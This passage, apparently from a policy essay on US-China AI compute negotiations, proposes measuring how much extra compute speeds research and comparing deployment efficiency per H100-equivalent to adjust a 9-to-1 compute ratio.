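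Labs could measure the research exponent by giving similar teams the same problem and different amounts of compute. If a team with four times the chips finished in half the time, Parrack's figure would be about right. For deployment, the two governments could run the same public set of tasks in their data centres and count how many each country finished per H100-equivalent. If Chinese sites finished twice as many as American ones, negotiators could treat the 9 to 1 ratio as 4.5 to 1, and if they finished half as many, the real ratio would be closer to 18 to 1.
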